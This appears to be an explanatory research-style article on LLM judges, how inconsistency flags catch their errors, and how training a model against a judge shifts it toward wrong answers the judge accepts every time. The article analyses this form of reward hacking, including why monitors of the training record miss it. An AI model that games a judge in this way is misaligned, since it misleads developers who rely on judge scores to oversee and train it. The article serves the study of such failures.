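# Does a judge's inconsistency still flag its errors once a model is trained against that judge?

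## Judges, inconsistency flags and training against a judge

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades what another model has written. Developers use judges to score benchmarks, to pick the best of several drafts, and to train other models, with the judge's grade as the reward. Judges make mistakes, and they also contradict themselves. A judge that sees the same answer twice may accept it the first time and reject it the second. Developers can detect such contradictions without an answer key, and on ordinary answers the contradictions carry some information about which verdicts are wrong. Whether they still do is a harder question when the answers come from a model trained entirely to produce what the judge accepts.

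### What a judge does

A judge receives a question and a response and returns a verdict. The verdict can be an accept or reject, a score or, when the judge sees two responses, a choice between them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used a simple accept-or-reject judge. It sees a problem from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school mathematics problems, and a proposed solution, and the prompt ends: "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model in training worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model with 7 billion parameters, accepted the answer.

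A false accept is a wrong response that the judge accepts. The false-accept rate, which most papers call the "false-positive rate", is the share of wrong responses that the judge accepts. Counting false accepts requires a gold label, a trusted verdict that the judge does not see, such as an answer key or a unit test for code. Wang and Zhou (2026) use GSM8K in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* because it comes with an answer key, which they can hide from the judge and later compare with its verdicts.

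Most practical uses of a judge have no answer key; if there were one, developers could train on it directly. The usual substitute is human labels, which are slow to collect. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts from the case of a million pairs of responses to compare. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, timed graduate-level researchers on such comparisons and found an average of 7.3 minutes for easy pairs and 10.4 for hard ones. At the easy rate, a million pairs would take about 120,000 hours. Human annotators also disagree with each other, and Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates of 66% and 63% on two well-known datasets.

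Some researchers therefore use models to produce the gold labels. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses the majority vote of three stronger models as its key. This is workable, but any mistake those models share becomes part of the key. Even a real answer key needs a program to extract the final answer from the response. Wang checked 300 accepted answers that the key had counted as wrong, taken from runs where the answer format had drifted, and found that the extraction program was at fault in 5.7% of them.

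A trained reward model does the same job as a prompted judge by a different route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard recipe. People look at pairs of responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. The developers then take a language model, put a final layer on top that outputs a single number, and fit it so that differences between the numbers predict the human choices:

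P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, a gap of two points to 88%. The reward model writes no reasoning and samples nothing, so the same response gets the same number every time.

Unlike a reward model, a prompted judge can give different verdicts on the same response. This can happen when it writes out some reasoning and samples its words at random, as chatbots normally do. Each response then has an acceptance probability, *a*, which is the chance that the judge accepts it on one call. A response with *a* = 0.9 is rejected about one time in ten. But a prompted judge can also be deterministic. Wang's judge writes no text. The training program measures how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No" as its next word and converts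 the difference into a score between 0 and 1, which is the same on every call, much like a reward model's score.

### Ways to expose inconsistency

An inconsistency flag is a rule that marks a verdict as doubtful when repeated or varied judgments of the same response disagree. The simplest way to get further verdicts is to ask again with nothing changed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, put each of 29 comparisons to two OpenAI models 50 times and recorded the flip rate, the share of calls that went against the majority verdict. The average was 13.6%, but about three in ten comparisons never flipped, and the highest rate was 56%. Fewer calls give a rougher measure of consistency. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* uses five identical calls and averages the agreement over the ten possible pairs of verdicts.

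When a judge compares two responses, its consistency can be tested by swapping their order. It should reach the same verdict on the two responses in either order. Feng and colleagues tried this on 1,120 pairs and found that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite failed to do so 25.3% of the time, and the much weaker Llama3-8B-Instruct 76.2% of the time. The test has no direct equivalent for judges that evaluate one response at a time, like those in Wang's and Zhou's training runs.

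Any prompted judge can be tested for inconsistency by rewording its prompt. When Yagubyan reworded a judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta made a gentler change, adding a string of 64 random characters to the judge's instructions, which should have no bearing on the verdict. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) instead varies the material being judged, using translations and paraphrases. Paraphrasing is riskier because it may shift the meaning slightly, and a changed verdict could then be correct.

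A judge can also disagree with itself across rating formats. Yagubyan had the same two models score each response separately from 1 to 10. The average gap between paired responses was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, even though both models often picked a firm winner when they had to choose. Comparing formats requires a rule for what counts as a contradiction. *Jagged Judges* uses both a two-way verdict and a 1-to-5 scale, and on the scale it generally counts only shifts of two or more points, so a shift from 4 to 3 does not usually count as a contradiction.

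Finally, a judge's verdicts can be compared with another judge's. Yagubyan's two models agreed on the majority winner in 22 of 29 comparisons. Unlike the other evidence, this comparison doesn't test whether a judge contradicts itself. Two judges may disagree even though each is consistent, and they may agree because both miss the same errors. Much of the research on trained models measures disagreement between judges, so those results don't show how often a single judge contradicts itself.

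The distinction matters most for judges that run deterministically. At "temperature zero" a language model always picks the most probable next word instead of sampling, so in principle repeating an identical input returns the same verdict, right or wrong, and can never raise a flag. In practice, verdicts still vary slightly. Yagubyan's flip rates at temperature zero fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other, and the remaining flips probably come from rounding differences and the way providers process requests in batches. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports the same effect in a widely used program for running models, where the output for a fixed input can depend on how many other inputs the program handles at once. This variation is not a sound basis for a flag, so for a deterministic judge or a reward model, inconsistency has to come from varied inputs or from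 other judges.

Using disagreement between verdicts to flag errors requires a limit on how much disagreement to accept. Jung and colleagues give the most careful method for setting it. They prompt a judge several times, each time with example preferences from a different human annotator, and average the resulting probabilities. When the simulated annotators disagree, the average moves closer to 50%. If it falls below a threshold, the system doesn't rely on the verdict and can pass the pair to a stronger judge. They choose the threshold on a calibration set, which had 500 human-labelled pairs in one experiment. They start with a very strict value and loosen it as long as the upper confidence bound on the error rate stays within the target. This guarantees, with high probability, that verdicts above the threshold agree with people at least as often as the user asked, provided that new pairs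 come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

### Training against a judge

The model in training is called the policy. A common way to train it against a judge is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Wang's runs show one turn of the loop at a small scale. The program takes 8 problems and has the policy write 8 solutions to each. The judge scores all 64. Within each group of eight, the program turns each score into an advantage:

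advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

It then adjusts the policy's weights to make the words in solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those in solutions with a negative advantage less likely. Wang repeats this for 150 to 250 steps, with fresh solutions each time.

Suppose the judge gives three of the eight solutions 0.9 and the other five 0.2. The mean is about 0.46 and the standard deviation about 0.34, so the three high scorers each get an advantage of +1.29 and the rest get −0.77. If one of the three wrongly added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, it still receives the same +1.29 as the two correct solutions, because the calculation doesn't use the gold label. If it had been the only one of the eight with the high score, its advantage would have been +2.65. A false accept therefore gets a larger advantage on a problem that the policy mostly fails than on one that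 it mostly gets right.

Training usually includes a penalty for moving the policy's output distribution too far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over responses the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become since the start of training. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Zero means no change, and 5 nats per response means that the policy's typical response has become roughly 150 times more probable. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the training objective. Wang omits this penalty and only records the divergence.

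Best-of-N selection is the crudest way to optimize against a judge: sample N responses, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. Unlike reinforcement learning, it doesn't change the model's weights, but the response it keeps is still optimized against the judge because it was chosen for its score. If 5% of a policy's responses to a problem are wrong in a way that the judge scores highly, a single sample will rarely be one of them, but 16 independent samples will include at least one 56% of the time. A wrong response of this kind is then selected unless a correct one scores higher.

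Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It adjusts the policy to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO uses the formula for reward models above, but replaces the learned score r with β times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since the start of training. The policy thus serves as its own reward model, and the constant β plays the role of the KL penalty, with larger values keeping the policy closer to where it began. DPO does not require the preferences to be correct. In the original method, people choose the preferred response. In Zhou's, one model writes candidate answers, judges them without an answer key, and then trains on pairs in which an answer it accepted is preferred to one it rejected.

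### From ordinary responses to optimized ones

A developer who checks a flag in advance, for example its threshold or the share of errors it catches, has to use responses with gold labels. Usually nobody has optimized those responses against the judge, and training then changes the responses that the model gives. Rafailov and colleagues cite this change as a reason for the KL penalty, because a reward model is accurate only near the distribution it learned from. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may no longer suffice as the policy changes, and experiments with retraining it along the way.

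Some of the change would happen even without optimization against the judge. During training, a judge scores batches of similar responses from a single model, whereas many benchmarks mix responses from strong and weak models. Feng and colleagues built a test set of each kind and found that judges were far more inconsistent on the responses from a single model. That difference alone would trigger an inconsistency flag more often.

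Optimization is different because the judge itself steers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) argues that the danger from a weakness in a judge depends on how often the policy produces the relevant pattern as well as how often the judge accepts it, so the judge's accuracy alone is not enough to determine the risk. Whether a flag catches the resulting errors also depends on whether the judge's verdicts on them vary between calls. Researchers who train against judges mainly measure how many wrong answers the judge accepts. That number could rise while the judge still gives inconsistent verdicts on them, in which case a flag would still catch them. But a judge can also be consistently wrong, as *Jagged Judges* notes, so the number could rise because the policy has moved towards wrong answers that the judge accepts on every call, which a flag would miss. A flag calibrated on ordinary responses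 has to work on responses selected by the judge's own scores, and its usefulness there depends on which kind of wrong answer is more common.

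## What an inconsistency flag detects on ordinary responses

Before training, how well an inconsistency flag works depends on what share of the judge's errors on ordinary responses recur on nearly every call rather than only occasionally.

### Splitting a judge's error

Take a wrong response with acceptance probability *a*, and write the judge's verdict as 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The right verdict is 0, so the expected squared error of a single call is simply *a*, which splits into two parts:

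a = a² + a(1 − a)

The *a*² term is the squared gap between the judge's average verdict and the right one, and making more calls doesn't shrink it. The *a*(1 − *a*) term is the variance from call to call. At *a* = 0.5, both terms are 0.25. At *a* = 0.95, *a*² is about 0.90 and the variance is about 0.05.

Only the variance can raise a flag. Suppose a developer calls the judge *k* times on the same response and the calls are independent. All of them accept with probability a^k and all of them reject with probability (1 − a)^k, so the chance that they are not unanimous is

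1 − a^k − (1 − a)^k

This includes cases where the first call rejected the response. If the first verdict is the one that counts, a false accept happens when that call accepts, and the flag then marks it unless the other k − 1 calls accept too. The chance of that is 1 − a^(k−1). For five calls:

| Acceptance probability of a wrong response | Chance that five calls are not unanimous | Chance that the flag marks a false accept on the first call |
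|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | over 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

At *a* = 0.99, a developer would need 69 calls for an even chance of seeing a rejection. For a deterministic judge, *a* is either 0 or 1, so the formula gives zero. If the developer rewords the prompt at random on each call, the same formula applies, with *a* averaged over the wordings.

The false-accept rate alone doesn't determine how many errors a flag will catch. Judge A might accept the same 30% of wrong responses on every call, while judge B accepts any wrong response with probability 0.3 on each call. Both have a false-accept rate of 30%, but a flag for disagreement among five calls would catch none of judge A's false accepts and 99% of judge B's.

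### Recall, precision and the errors left over

Three measures describe how well a flag works, and all require gold labels. Flag recall is the share of the judge's false accepts that the flag marks. Precision is the share of marked verdicts that are wrong. The unflagged error rate is the share of unmarked verdicts that are wrong, and it matters most to a developer who plans to trust every unmarked verdict.

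Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, published the counts needed to work out all three. Despite the title, their models were answering finance questions and not judging answers, so the errors are wrong answers instead of false accepts, but the arithmetic is the same. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions from three sets of professional exam questions and one set of calculations from financial tables. Each question also came in altered versions, for example with the options reordered, the wording paraphrased or the text translated. The researchers scored how well a model's answers agreed across versions, from 0 to 1. If a score below 0.8 raises the flag, their 23,170 observations divide like this:

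| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 801 | 1,577 | 2,378 |
| Not flagged | 1,213 | 19,579 | 20,792 |

The inconsistency flag is clearly informative, but it misses most errors. It catches 801 of 2,014, a recall of 40%. Of the answers it flags, 34% are wrong (its precision), compared with 5.8% of unflagged answers and 8.7% of all answers. A flagged answer is almost six times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one.

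A stricter threshold helped little because most of the missed errors were already at or near perfect consistency. When Zhang and colleagues required perfect agreement, unflagged wrong answers fell only from 5.24% to 5.05% of the total, which puts recall at about 42%.

To set a threshold, a developer collects responses with gold labels, computes each one's inconsistency score, and calculates recall, precision and the unflagged error rate at every cut-off. With five calls and a yes-or-no verdict, the only useful options are to flag any dissent or to flag only 3–2 splits. Flagging only 3–2 splits lowers the chance of flagging a response with *a* = 0.5 from 94% to 63%, and one with *a* = 0.95 from 23% to 2%. The benefit is fewer flags on correct verdicts.

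The sample also has to be large enough. If 12 of 300 unflagged verdicts are wrong, the observed error rate is 4%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 6.4%. A developer who uses an upper bound, as Jung and colleagues do, and wants at most 5% errors among unflagged verdicts would have to reject that threshold or label more responses.

### How often judges contradict themselves

Judges usually repeat their verdicts, and the contradictions are concentrated in a minority of items. In Yagubyan's experiment, the average flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, while eight of the 29 comparisons had flip rates above 20%. The experiment deliberately used hard comparisons, between two good responses that scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average.

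Yagubyan also estimated how many calls it takes to find a judge's usual verdict, by drawing smaller samples at random from the 50 calls. On average, a majority vote needed 11 calls to match the 50-call majority 95% of the time, and 15 on the least stable comparisons. Five calls are therefore often too few to find the judge's usual verdict on a close case, although they may be enough to show that its verdicts vary. The experiment had no gold labels for checking whether the majority verdicts were correct.

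Stronger judges contradict themselves less, at least on some tasks. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature zero ten times on each of 50 comparisons, and the model gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether an AI agent had been honest about leaving some files unread. Researchers repeated each of 774 verdicts eight times, and all eight repeats agreed in 91.1% of cases. *Jagged Judges* tested nine frontier models with repeated calls, random characters in the prompt and reordered arguments. Between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed on average across these tests, even though the researchers had selected items on which judges were likely to be uncertain.

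A low flip rate limits how much a flag can catch. If a judge is wrong on 10% of responses and contradicts itself on 5%, the flag can't catch more than half of the errors, even if every contradiction falls on a wrong response.

A more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small judges score each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly consistent scores 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but LLaMA's scores matched human ratings less well. On mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.03 for LLaMA and 0.51 for Qwen.

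### Whether contradictions point to errors

The best evidence on individual verdicts from a single judge comes from swapping the order of the two responses being compared. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open models on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark with a known correct choice for each pair. The models changed their choice on 32% to 50% of pairs after the swap. The original verdict was right 60% to 69% of the time on pairs where the choice held, compared with 47% to 51% where it flipped.

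The figure for flipped pairs is close to a half because a judge that picks a different response in each order must be right once and wrong once, so its accuracy over the two orders is exactly 50%. Among the pairs that didn't flip, 31% to 40% of the verdicts were still wrong. Together, these ranges imply that a swap flag would catch roughly 36% to 63% of errors, depending on the judge. Repeating the comparison in the same order would have caught none, because the judges ran deterministically. In a test on 100 pairs, no verdict changed.

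Other researchers report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. For a flag, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher inconsistency score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tried to predict when the majority vote of a panel of 5 to 17 judges was wrong. Across five benchmarks, four existing measures of the panel's uncertainty had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.79. Their own score had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.79. It also uses how far each judge departs from what the rest of the panel would predict and, where the data allow, how much verdicts change when the prompt or order changes.

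The new score sorts well enough to be useful. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the panel was wrong 23% of the time overall and 6% of the time in the half the score ranked as safest. On Chatbot Arena, where the labels are human preferences, the error rate fell only from 34% to 20%. But Ba and colleagues mainly measured disagreement between judges, not a single judge's contradictions.

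Some judges expose their acceptance probability directly, so it doesn't have to be estimated from repeated calls. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared the probability that three open models gave to "yes" with their yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics problems. The probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87, against 0.52 to 0.70 for the verdict. A single verdict therefore loses much of the information in the judge's probabilities, and repeated sampling can recover some of it. However, these AUROCs don't give the share of false accepts with a middling probability, which determines flag recall.

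Repeated sampling also gives a confidence estimate, the share of calls that agree with the verdict, but this estimate is often far from the judge's real accuracy. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a probe, a small linear model trained on gold labels to predict from the judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. For six judges comparing responses to problems with checkable answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13 to 26 percentage points with ten samples per verdict and 2 to 8 points with the probe. On JudgeBench, which was not used to train the probe, the gap was 12 to 28 points with sampling and 5 to 14 with the probe.

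The probe lost its advantage on RewardBench, an easier benchmark, where its confidence scores were too low and it did worse than sampling for five of the six judges. Calibration also differs from ranking, since a score can be 20 points too high everywhere and still rank the errors lowest. Even so, Radharapu and colleagues' results suggest that a judge's internal state contains information about errors that its repeated verdicts don't reveal. Unlike a flag based on repetition, a probe can assign low confidence to a verdict that never changes.

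### Contradictions that come from the format

Flags also fire when nothing is wrong, sometimes because the rating scale is coarse. A judge that gives two responses 4 out of 5 and then prefers one of them in a direct comparison is formally inconsistent, but the scale may have been too coarse to show a small difference. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found conflicts between scores and comparisons in 23.3% of pairs judged by Llama-3.1-70B. The conflicts fell to 14.9% when the judge used a finer scale and its possible scores were averaged, weighted by their probabilities.

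Ties cause a similar problem. A judge may call A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefer A to C. Wang and colleagues combined the judge's probabilities from both orders and took the most likely outcome, which cut contradictions among sets of comparisons, including circular preferences, from 15.2% to 4.4%. The judge hadn't changed in either case, so a large share of the original contradictions came from how the researchers collected its verdicts.

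Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked inside five open models to find out why a judge's verdict can change with the answer format. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers traced which internal connections carried the difference between a high and a low rating, and between a yes and a no. The two formats shared much of the computation, but separate components near the end turned the result into a number or a word. In Gemma, on a task about grammatical sentences, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed served both formats, 9 served only the ratings and 5 only the labels.

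If that account is right, a flag that compares formats partly measures the last step of producing an answer, and the judge's assessment of the response may be the same in both formats. The developer can still use such a flag but should measure its precision separately from that of a flag based on repeated calls.

Close comparisons also raise flags, even when the judge has made no clear error. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that inconsistency in pairwise judging comes mostly from responses of similar quality, on which a well-calibrated judge should often waver. Human judges tend to disagree on these pairs too. A flag on such a pair may correctly indicate that neither response is much better. This is useful for ranking models, but it is different from finding a wrong answer that the judge accepted.

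Pushing back on the judge is a particularly poor way to expose errors. *Jagged Judges* challenged verdicts with, for example, a counterargument or a claim that three reviewers disagreed. Judges changed their verdicts far more often than under plain repetition, and mostly moved away from the correct label. When a yes-or-no judge moves away from the correct label, its original verdict was right, so a flag based on pushback would mark correct verdicts more often than wrong ones.

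### Errors that judges repeat

Judges' errors on ordinary responses follow patterns. For *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) wrote 210 short science answers so that the correct verdict on each point of a ten-point checklist was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing and denied it for only 0.1% of those that were present. Of its 85 errors, 25 fell on 5 of the 130 checklist lines. Zhu didn't repeat the calls, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors would recur. But because they cluster on a few lines and almost all give undeserved credit, they look more like a fixed misreading than chance.

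A judge's verdicts can also be stable because the judge misses changes that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims. Some edits changed only the style, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made the claim broader or more certain than the evidence allowed, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim of improvement in all basins. Human annotators decided which way the correct verdict should move. At settings where seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the style edits, they changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. These judges would appear highly reliable in a test that only rephrases the response, even though they missed about two-thirds of the edits that altered the meaning.

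Other judges also tend to share a judge's confident errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a judge that writes no text and returns only a probability for each permitted answer. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of human-rated responses, 84 in all, and checked three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. Of the 252 LLM verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%, based on how often each LLM judge gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. For Perplexity's Decider, another model of this type, 218 of 252 LLM verdicts (86.5%) matched its wrong answer, against an expected 47.9%.

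Some of these confident errors may not be real errors. Six of the seven sets had several human raters, and on those sets the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The judges may have agreed on a reasonable verdict that differed from the averaged label. Still, a second judge would rarely have flagged these verdicts. Jev's own confidence predicted its errors only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70 on six of the sets and 0.49 on the seventh, a collection of learner essays.

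Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. Under the standard formula for equally correlated measurements, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), ten judges with that correlation are worth about 3.5 independent ones.

Rao and Callison-Burch also ran Jev five times on a set of chemistry answers graded by teaching assistants. About 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, while 19% were wrong in the main run. Even if every change had exposed an error, a flag based on those five runs would have caught roughly one error in six at most. Stable errors were therefore common even though nobody had trained a policy against Jev to produce the answers, and a policy could find those errors if training rewards the responses that trigger them.

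## How optimization moves responses toward stable errors

When a model is trained against a judge, a wrong response that the judge accepts on nearly every call earns more reward, on average, than one it accepts half the time. Training should therefore make the errors that the judge almost always accepts more common. An inconsistency flag misses these errors, so its recall should fall. This prediction comes from a mathematical model rather than a measurement, and the size of the drop depends on the mix of errors a real judge makes.

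### Why training rewards acceptance probability

Suppose a judge samples its reasoning and gives a reward of 1 for an accept and 0 for a reject. The judge sometimes accepts a wrong response with *a* = 0.1, and that training step makes the response more likely. But the policy writes similar responses at other steps, and the judge rejects about nine in ten of them. Over many calls, the mean reward approaches *a*. A run has plenty of calls for this to happen. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, each run used 256 responses per step for 300 steps, or 76,800 verdicts.

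The policy rarely repeats a response word for word, so the averaging is over similar responses. If the judge accepts solutions with a certain kind of mistake 95% of the time, making that mistake earns an average reward of about 0.95, regardless of the question.

As in the earlier GRPO example, correct responses get no extra credit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that when the judge is fixed, the training record (the prompts, responses, verdicts and gradients) is statistically the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong, so a monitor that reads only this record cannot detect the errors. The judge in that paper always gives the same verdict on the same response. If the judge samples its verdicts instead, a developer can call it repeatedly to estimate *a*, but this helps only if wrong responses tend to have a lower *a* than right ones, and training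 makes wrong responses with a low *a* rarer.

GRPO, the training method described earlier, rewards a response relative to others on the same question. If the judge accepts a share *q* of those, a response's expected advantage is roughly

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

On a hard question where the judge accepts 20% of responses, a wrong response with *a* = 0.5 has an expected advantage of +0.75, and one with *a* = 0.95 has +1.88. Once the judge accepts 65% of responses, these advantages fall to −0.31 and +0.63. An unstable error can therefore become more common early in training, then less common once the policy has found responses that the judge accepts more reliably.

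### The optimum under a KL penalty

When training includes a KL penalty with weight β, the model has an exact solution. The policy that maximizes average acceptance minus β times the KL divergence gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(a / β)

Making one response slightly more likely adds, per unit of probability, its *a* to the average reward and β × (log(trained probability / starting probability) + 1) to the penalty. At the optimum, the net gain must be the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would increase the average reward minus the penalty. So log(trained probability / starting probability) equals a/β plus a constant, which gives the formula.

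*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation and describes the result as the starting policy exponentially tilted by the reward. The formula, which physicists call the Boltzmann distribution, is much older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces how several fields arrived at it separately. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) states it for rewards between 0 and 1, the range of an acceptance probability.

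For two responses to the same question, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp((a₁ − a₂)/β), so only the difference in *a* matters. At 1/β = 5, a response with *a* = 0.95 gains a factor of 9.5 over one with *a* = 0.5 and a factor of 70 over one with *a* = 0.1. A response with *a* = 0.99 gains only a factor of 1.2 over the one with 0.95. With a moderate penalty, training therefore moves the policy away from unstable errors but has little effect on the balance between errors that are already stable. At 1/β = 50, the response with *a* = 0.99 would gain a factor of 7.4 over the one with 0.95.

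Some developers train without a KL penalty, as Wang did. In the simplest idealized update, each step multiplies each response's probability by exp(step size × a) and rescales the results. After many steps, this gives the same formula with the total amount of training in place of 1/β, and the formula has no limit on how large the tilt can grow.

### A worked example

Suppose that before training, 60% of a policy's wrong responses to a question have *a* = 0.1, 30% have *a* = 0.5 and 10% have *a* = 0.95. A developer calls the judge five times on each response, takes the majority verdict, and flags the response if the verdicts differ.

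The majority accepts 0.9% of the responses with *a* = 0.1, 50% of those with *a* = 0.5 and 99.9% of those with *a* = 0.95. Weighting these rates by each group's share of wrong responses gives a false-accept rate of about 26%. All five calls accept almost none of the responses with *a* = 0.1, 3% of those with *a* = 0.5 and 77% of those with *a* = 0.95, or 8.7% of all wrong responses. The flag misses these unanimous accepts and catches the rest of the 26%, so its recall is about 66%.

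Applying the formula changes the shares but none of the acceptance probabilities:

| 1/β | Wrong responses with a = 0.1 / 0.5 / 0.95 | False-accept rate | Flag recall | Chance that two calls disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 60% / 30% / 10% | 26% | 66% | 26.8% |
| 1 | 47% / 35% / 18% | 36% | 58% | 27.6% |
| 2 | 33% / 37% / 30% | 49% | 50% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 6% / 23% / 71% | 83% | 32% | 19.2% |
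| 10 | 0% / 3% / 97% | 98% | 24% | 10.8% |
| Limit | 0% / 0% / 100% | almost 100% | 23% | 9.5% |

At 1/β = 5, recall has fallen by half. Undetected errors have grown by more than this fall suggests, because false accepts have also increased. The judge now accepts 56% of wrong responses without a single dissenting call, up from 8.7%. This takes only a small shift in the policy. If every response to the question is wrong, the KL divergence at 1/β = 5 is about 1.2 nats.

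The bottom row depends on the most stable error the policy can produce. If the policy could also write wrong responses with *a* = 0.99, strong enough optimization would bring recall down to about 5%. If every wrong response had the same *a*, the formula would leave their shares, and therefore recall, unchanged.

The table covers only wrong responses, and training usually makes these rarer. Suppose half of the policy's responses to the question were correct at the start, all with *a* = 0.95. At 1/β = 5, the policy would be right 88% of the time. Flag recall would still fall from 66% to 32%, because correct responses don't affect the relative frequencies of the wrong ones, but the error rate among unflagged verdicts would rise only from 7.1% to 9.1%. That error rate would be a more serious problem if the judge accepted some wrong responses more reliably than correct ones, because training would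 then favour those wrong responses over the correct ones as well as over other wrong ones.

### A ceiling on disagreement

A developer doesn't need to know the whole mix of acceptance probabilities to see that disagreement must become rare. Two independent calls on the same response disagree with probability 2a(1 − a). Averaged over responses, this is twice the mean of *a* minus twice the mean of *a*². The mean of the squares is never less than the square of the mean, so if ā is mean acceptance, then on average two calls disagree at most

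2ā(1 − ā)

of the time. At a mean acceptance of 95% the limit is 9.5%, and at 99% it is 2%. The same reasoning works for the chance that five calls aren't unanimous, which can't exceed 23% at a mean acceptance of 95% or 5% at 99%. No gold labels are necessary, because for a yes-or-no reward ā is simply the average reward in the training log.

Under this limit, disagreement can still rise before it falls. Two calls disagree most often at *a* = 0.5, and a policy may produce such borderline responses as it moves from rejected responses to stably accepted ones. In the worked example, disagreement rises from 26.8% to 27.6%, while flag recall drops from 66% to 58%. A developer who tracked only how often the flag fired would see a slight increase and miss the drop in recall.

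A falling disagreement rate also doesn't show that the flag has stopped working. A policy that has learned to solve the problems also produces responses that the judge accepts every time, and the flag should not mark those. If 2% of responses are wrong and the flag marks 2% of responses, it could still be marking every error.

Gold labels allow a tighter limit that applies to the errors themselves. Let *f* be the false-accept rate on a single call, which equals the mean of *a* over wrong responses. A second call rejects at most a share 1 − f of the false accepts, and four further calls produce at least one rejection on at most 1 − f⁴ of them. When the judge accepts 50% of wrong responses, the limits are 50% for one further call and 94% for four. They fall to 10% and 34% when it accepts 90%, and to 1% and about 4% when it accepts 99%. A very high false-accept rate therefore shows, without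 any repeated calls, that such calls would catch few errors. A moderate rate is much less informative, because the share caught reaches the limit only if every wrong response has the same *a*, and it can be as low as zero if the judge never varies.

### Selected luck and learned bias

Best-of-N selection on a single noisy score produces a different kind of error. Suppose 16 responses are equally good and a judge's scores for them differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks 0.88 points better than it is. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) derives the general rule that the expected best score is the mean plus the standard deviation times a factor that grows slowly with N. If the judge scores the winner again with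 independent noise, the winner's average lead falls to zero. An inconsistency flag is well suited to this case because it relies on such gaps between repeated scores.

Usually the responses also differ in ways that persist when the judge scores them again. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates how much of the winner's lead comes from these lasting differences and how much from luck. If lasting differences account for 75% of the variance in scores and fresh noise for 25%, a winner that leads the average by 2 points should lead by about 1.5 when scored again. But the lasting differences include the judge's fixed biases as well as real differences in quality, so the second score removes the half-point of luck and leaves any bias in place.

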